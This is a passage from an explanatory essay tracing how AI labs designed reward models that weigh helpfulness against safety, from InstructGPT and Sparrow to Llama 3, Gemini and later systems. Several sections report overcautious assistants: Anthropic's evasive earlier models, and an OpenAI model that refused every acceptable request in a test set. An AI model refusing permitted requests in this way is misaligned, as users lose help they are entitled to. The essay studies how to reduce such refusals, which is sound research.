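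During evaluation, Ouyang and colleagues also collected judgements much like those behind Sparrow's rule reward model, asking labellers whether an answer contained violent content, gave harmful advice or denigrated a protected group. They used these yes-or-no labels to compare models, not to train a reward model. Most of the problems were too rare in answers to customers' prompts to show statistically significant differences between models, so a classifier would have had few violations to learn from. Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta had far more examples because they had asked people to provoke bad behaviour, so how sharply a developer faced the conflict depended partly on where it got its prompts.

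### Anthropic changed the labels and kept one model

In December 2022, three months after Sparrow, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published *Constitutional AI*. They again trained the assistant against one preference model. People still compared answers for helpfulness, but a language model now judged harmlessness. It read two answers to a harmful prompt and chose between them according to a written principle, drawn at random from a list of 16. The researchers trained the preference model on both sets of comparisons, 135,296 from people and 182,831 from AI.

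The new assistant was "virtually never evasive", even though harmlessness comparisons made up about 57% of this mixture, compared with 27% of the data Anthropic had reported in April. If the evasive answers had come simply from combining two goals in one model, the larger share of harmlessness data should have made them more common. Anthropic had changed other things too, such as first training the assistant on its own revised answers, but the result still supports Anthropic's earlier view that the labels largely caused the evasiveness.

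The comparison with Anthropic's older assistants is less fair than it looks. The crowdworkers who tested the models were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, but the older assistants had learned from crowdworkers who were not told this.

*Constitutional AI* also reports separate helpfulness and harmlessness scores for the same answers, which the April paper does not. The researchers had a model revise its answers to harmful prompts several times, then scored each revision with three preference models, one trained on helpfulness, one on harmlessness and one on both. The harmlessness and combined scores rose with each revision, while the helpfulness score fell. Anthropic had therefore built the models it needed for a two-part reward, and its researchers had read about Sparrow, but they used the separate scores only for measurement.

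### GPT-4: a main reward model plus written rubrics

A year after InstructGPT, OpenAI added a separate signal. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a main reward model, which predicted labellers' average preference, and a set of "rule-based reward models". OpenAI did not train these on ratings. Each was a copy of GPT-4 that received an answer and a written rubric, and sometimes the user's prompt, and then classified the answer. One rubric had four categories:

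- a refusal in the desired style;
- a refusal in an undesired style, such as an evasive one;
- an answer containing disallowed content;
- a safe answer that did not refuse.

On prompts that requested harmful content, OpenAI could reward refusals. On prompts known to be safe, it could reward the model for *not* refusing.

OpenAI's reason was similar to DeepMind's. When the instructions to labellers left a case unclear, ordinary RLHF could produce a model that both gave advice on committing crimes and refused harmless requests. A rubric let the researchers specify what they wanted in each kind of case.

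OpenAI only partly separated helpfulness from safety. Both signals covered safety, because OpenAI also told the labellers for the main reward model to reward refusals of certain prompts. The two signals could conflict, so to combine them OpenAI rewrote some of the conflicting comparisons and calculated weights that let the rubrics override the main model where it scored unwanted responses too highly.

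The GPT-4 report came out four months before Llama 2, so OpenAI is another possible source of Meta's separate safety score. But Touvron and colleagues cite only Anthropic when they explain why they used two models.

### Rule Based Rewards: fitting the rules to the helpfulness score

Mu and colleagues at OpenAI published a more explicit separation in 2024. They started with a reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons, none of which involved potentially unsafe requests. A language model then graded each answer on simple statements, such as whether it contained a short apology or judgemental language. The total reward was

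total reward = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ,

where each φ is usually the estimated probability that a statement is true, and each w is a weight. The researchers used between 18 and 23 such features, depending on whether the model should comply, refuse firmly or decline with sympathy.

They chose the weights by minimising

loss = max(0, 1 + total reward of worse answer − total reward of better answer).

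Suppose the helpfulness model gives dangerous instructions a score of 2 and a good refusal 0.5. Without the rules, the loss is 2.5. The loss falls to zero only when the rule terms favour the refusal by at least 2.5 points, which puts the refusal's total at least one point ahead.

Mu and colleagues list two differences from Sparrow besides the fitted weights. DeepMind collected more than 14,000 human-annotated conversations, while OpenAI used an AI grader and needed only 518 answers labelled by its researchers to tune the grader's instructions. OpenAI also applied the grader's judgements directly during reinforcement learning, without first training a reward model to reproduce them.

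The method depended on a capable grader. The largest model judged the statements correctly 93.6% of the time, and the smallest only 43.8%. Once a developer had a model that good, it could add a rule by writing a prompt instead of collecting a new dataset. Because this took less work, separate scores could have become more common after 2023 even if nobody copied an earlier design.

OpenAI compared the method with a single reward model trained on both helpfulness and human safety comparisons. Researchers judged the resulting models' answers without knowing which model wrote them.

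| Reward used in training | Answers without disallowed content | Acceptable requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness model only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| One model trained on helpfulness and safety | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| Helpfulness model plus rules | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The rules led to slightly less safety but far fewer needless refusals. However, the single model learned about safety from people, while the rules relied on an AI grader, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of separating the scores.

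An assistant trained against an earlier version of the single model refused every acceptable request in the test set. Safety data made up only 1% of that reward model's comparisons, but for acceptable requests they included three times as many examples favouring refusal as examples against it. The researchers fixed this by adding examples of refusals as bad answers, and kept the single model for the comparison. OpenAI had thus run into the conflict with its own data and found that better data could reduce it. Adding the rules to the corrected model cut needless refusals by a further 16%.

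### Meta returned to one reward model

Meta stopped using two separate reward models within a year. For Llama 3, released in July 2024, it trained one reward model "covering different capabilities", according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. The paper does not explain the change in its description of reward modelling.

The change in training method may be part of the explanation. Meta used the Llama 3 reward model to choose the best of 10 to 30 candidate answers, then trained the policy on the chosen answers. After that it used DPO, which needs no reward score. Meta also tried PPO, for which Llama 2 had needed its formula, but found that DPO took less computation and worked better. But the change in method can't be the whole explanation, because the first four versions of Llama 2-Chat used two reward models without PPO.

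Meta still judged safety separately outside training, releasing Llama Guard 3, a classifier that developers can use to check users' requests and Llama 3's answers. In English, checking both cut violations by 86% but roughly doubled false refusals. Developers can turn the classifier on for only some categories of harm, so they can adjust the balance between violations and false refusals without retraining Llama 3.

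Meta's reversal is strong evidence that the conflict didn't make two reward models necessary. Meta had experience with both designs when it built its next, much larger model with a single reward model.

### Google's mixed signals

*Gemini* (2023) describes how Google collected feedback on creativity, safety, factuality and other criteria for the first Gemini models. Raters compared answers and also judged some individually. The model card mentions architectural changes for "multi-objective reward models", which suggests a network with several outputs, but it isn't clear how Google combined them.

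Google's smaller open models seem to have had a simpler design. *Gemma* (2024) describes one reward function trained on pairs of answers with the Bradley–Terry model, "similarly to Gemini". This could mean that Gemini also combined its several objectives into one score, or only that both used paired comparisons.

In *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google divided the reward by type of judge, combining a model trained on human preferences with a "Critic", a language model that grades answers against a rubric. This resembles GPT-4's arrangement more than Llama 2's, since a rubric can cover either helpfulness or safety.

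Google still measured helpfulness and safety separately. In automated adversarial tests, violations of its policy on dangerous content fell from 43.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 24.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and helpfulness failures fell from 8.9% to 6.1%.

### Other designs from 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's 2025 method for GPT-5 multiplied a helpfulness score by a safety score, so OpenAI had moved from one reward model to two explicit scores in about three years. *SafeWork-R1* (2025) and *COSMO-RL* (2025), which describe training for models that handle images as well as text, divide the reward differently. Both use a weighted sum of four rewards, for attention to the important parts of an image, helpfulness, format and the particular task. The helpfulness reward also covers careful responses to risky requests, and the task reward covers both safety and factual accuracy. The formulas are the same and the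 descriptions are very similar, so the two designs were probably not invented independently.

The reward model in *Pragma-VL* (2026) is a single network that outputs separate scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, along with a combined score that weighs them according to the user's request. The researchers argue that learning the goals together makes the reward model more accurate than training each output independently. Meta had expected the reverse when it separated its models.

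*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends separate reward models and gives safety twice the weight of helpfulness, because a harmful answer is much worse than a mediocre one. Companies' own designs have varied more than this advice suggests.

### Whose work did the developers cite?

The table lists the main systems from 2022 to 2024, with the earlier work their developers cite when discussing these goals or the reward.

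| System | Reward design | Earlier work cited |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, March 2022 | One reward model | Anthropic's 2021 assistant paper |
| Constitutional AI, December 2022 | One preference model | Anthropic's April 2022 paper; Sparrow |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Main reward model plus rubrics | Sparrow; DeepMind's automated red-teaming; *Constitutional AI* |
| Gemini, December 2023 | "Multi-objective" reward models | Anthropic's 2022 work; LaMDA |
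| Gemma, March 2024 | One reward function | Gemini; earlier RLHF research, including InstructGPT |
| Llama 3, July 2024 | One reward model | Llama 2 |
| Rule Based Rewards, 2024 | Helpfulness model plus rules | Sparrow; Anthropic's April 2022 paper; *BeaverTails*; *Safe RLHF* |

OpenAI mentions DeepMind's Sparrow both times it describes rule-based rewards, so if another lab influenced that design, it was more likely DeepMind than Anthropic. But OpenAI calls its GPT-4 method "related to" Sparrow, which doesn't establish that the idea came from Sparrow.

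Mu and colleagues also list Anthropic's April 2022 paper among studies that improve safety by methods such as separating signals of helpfulness and harmlessness. Anthropic did collect separate data for the two, but its reward combined them. Citations like this could lead readers to think Anthropic introduced separate reward models.

Llama 2 gets little credit for using two reward models. The Rule Based Rewards paper does not cite it, and the Llama 3 paper cites it for the training objective and the repeated rounds of training rather than for the two models.

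### How much can these cases show?

Only InstructGPT and LaMDA predate Anthropic's April 2022 report. LaMDA scored safety separately and InstructGPT did not, so it is unclear from these two cases what developers would have done without Anthropic. InstructGPT also wasn't fully independent of Anthropic. Ouyang and colleagues took the terms "helpful", "honest" and "harmless" from Anthropic's 2021 assistant paper, and Amanda Askell had worked on InstructGPT before moving to Anthropic.

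Every later developer could have read Anthropic's report, so one that separated its scores could have done so because of Anthropic's finding, Sparrow's example or its own experience. The developers that kept or returned to one reward model are more informative. Anthropic and Meta did so even though both knew about the conflict and had already trained separate models, so facing the conflict and knowing about it were not enough to make a company use separate models in the reward.

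There are also very few cases, and most come from the same four companies. The companies choose what to disclose, and their wording can hide differences in design. For example, Google's overview of Gemini's training refers to "a Reward Model", but the detailed description a few paragraphs later uses the plural.
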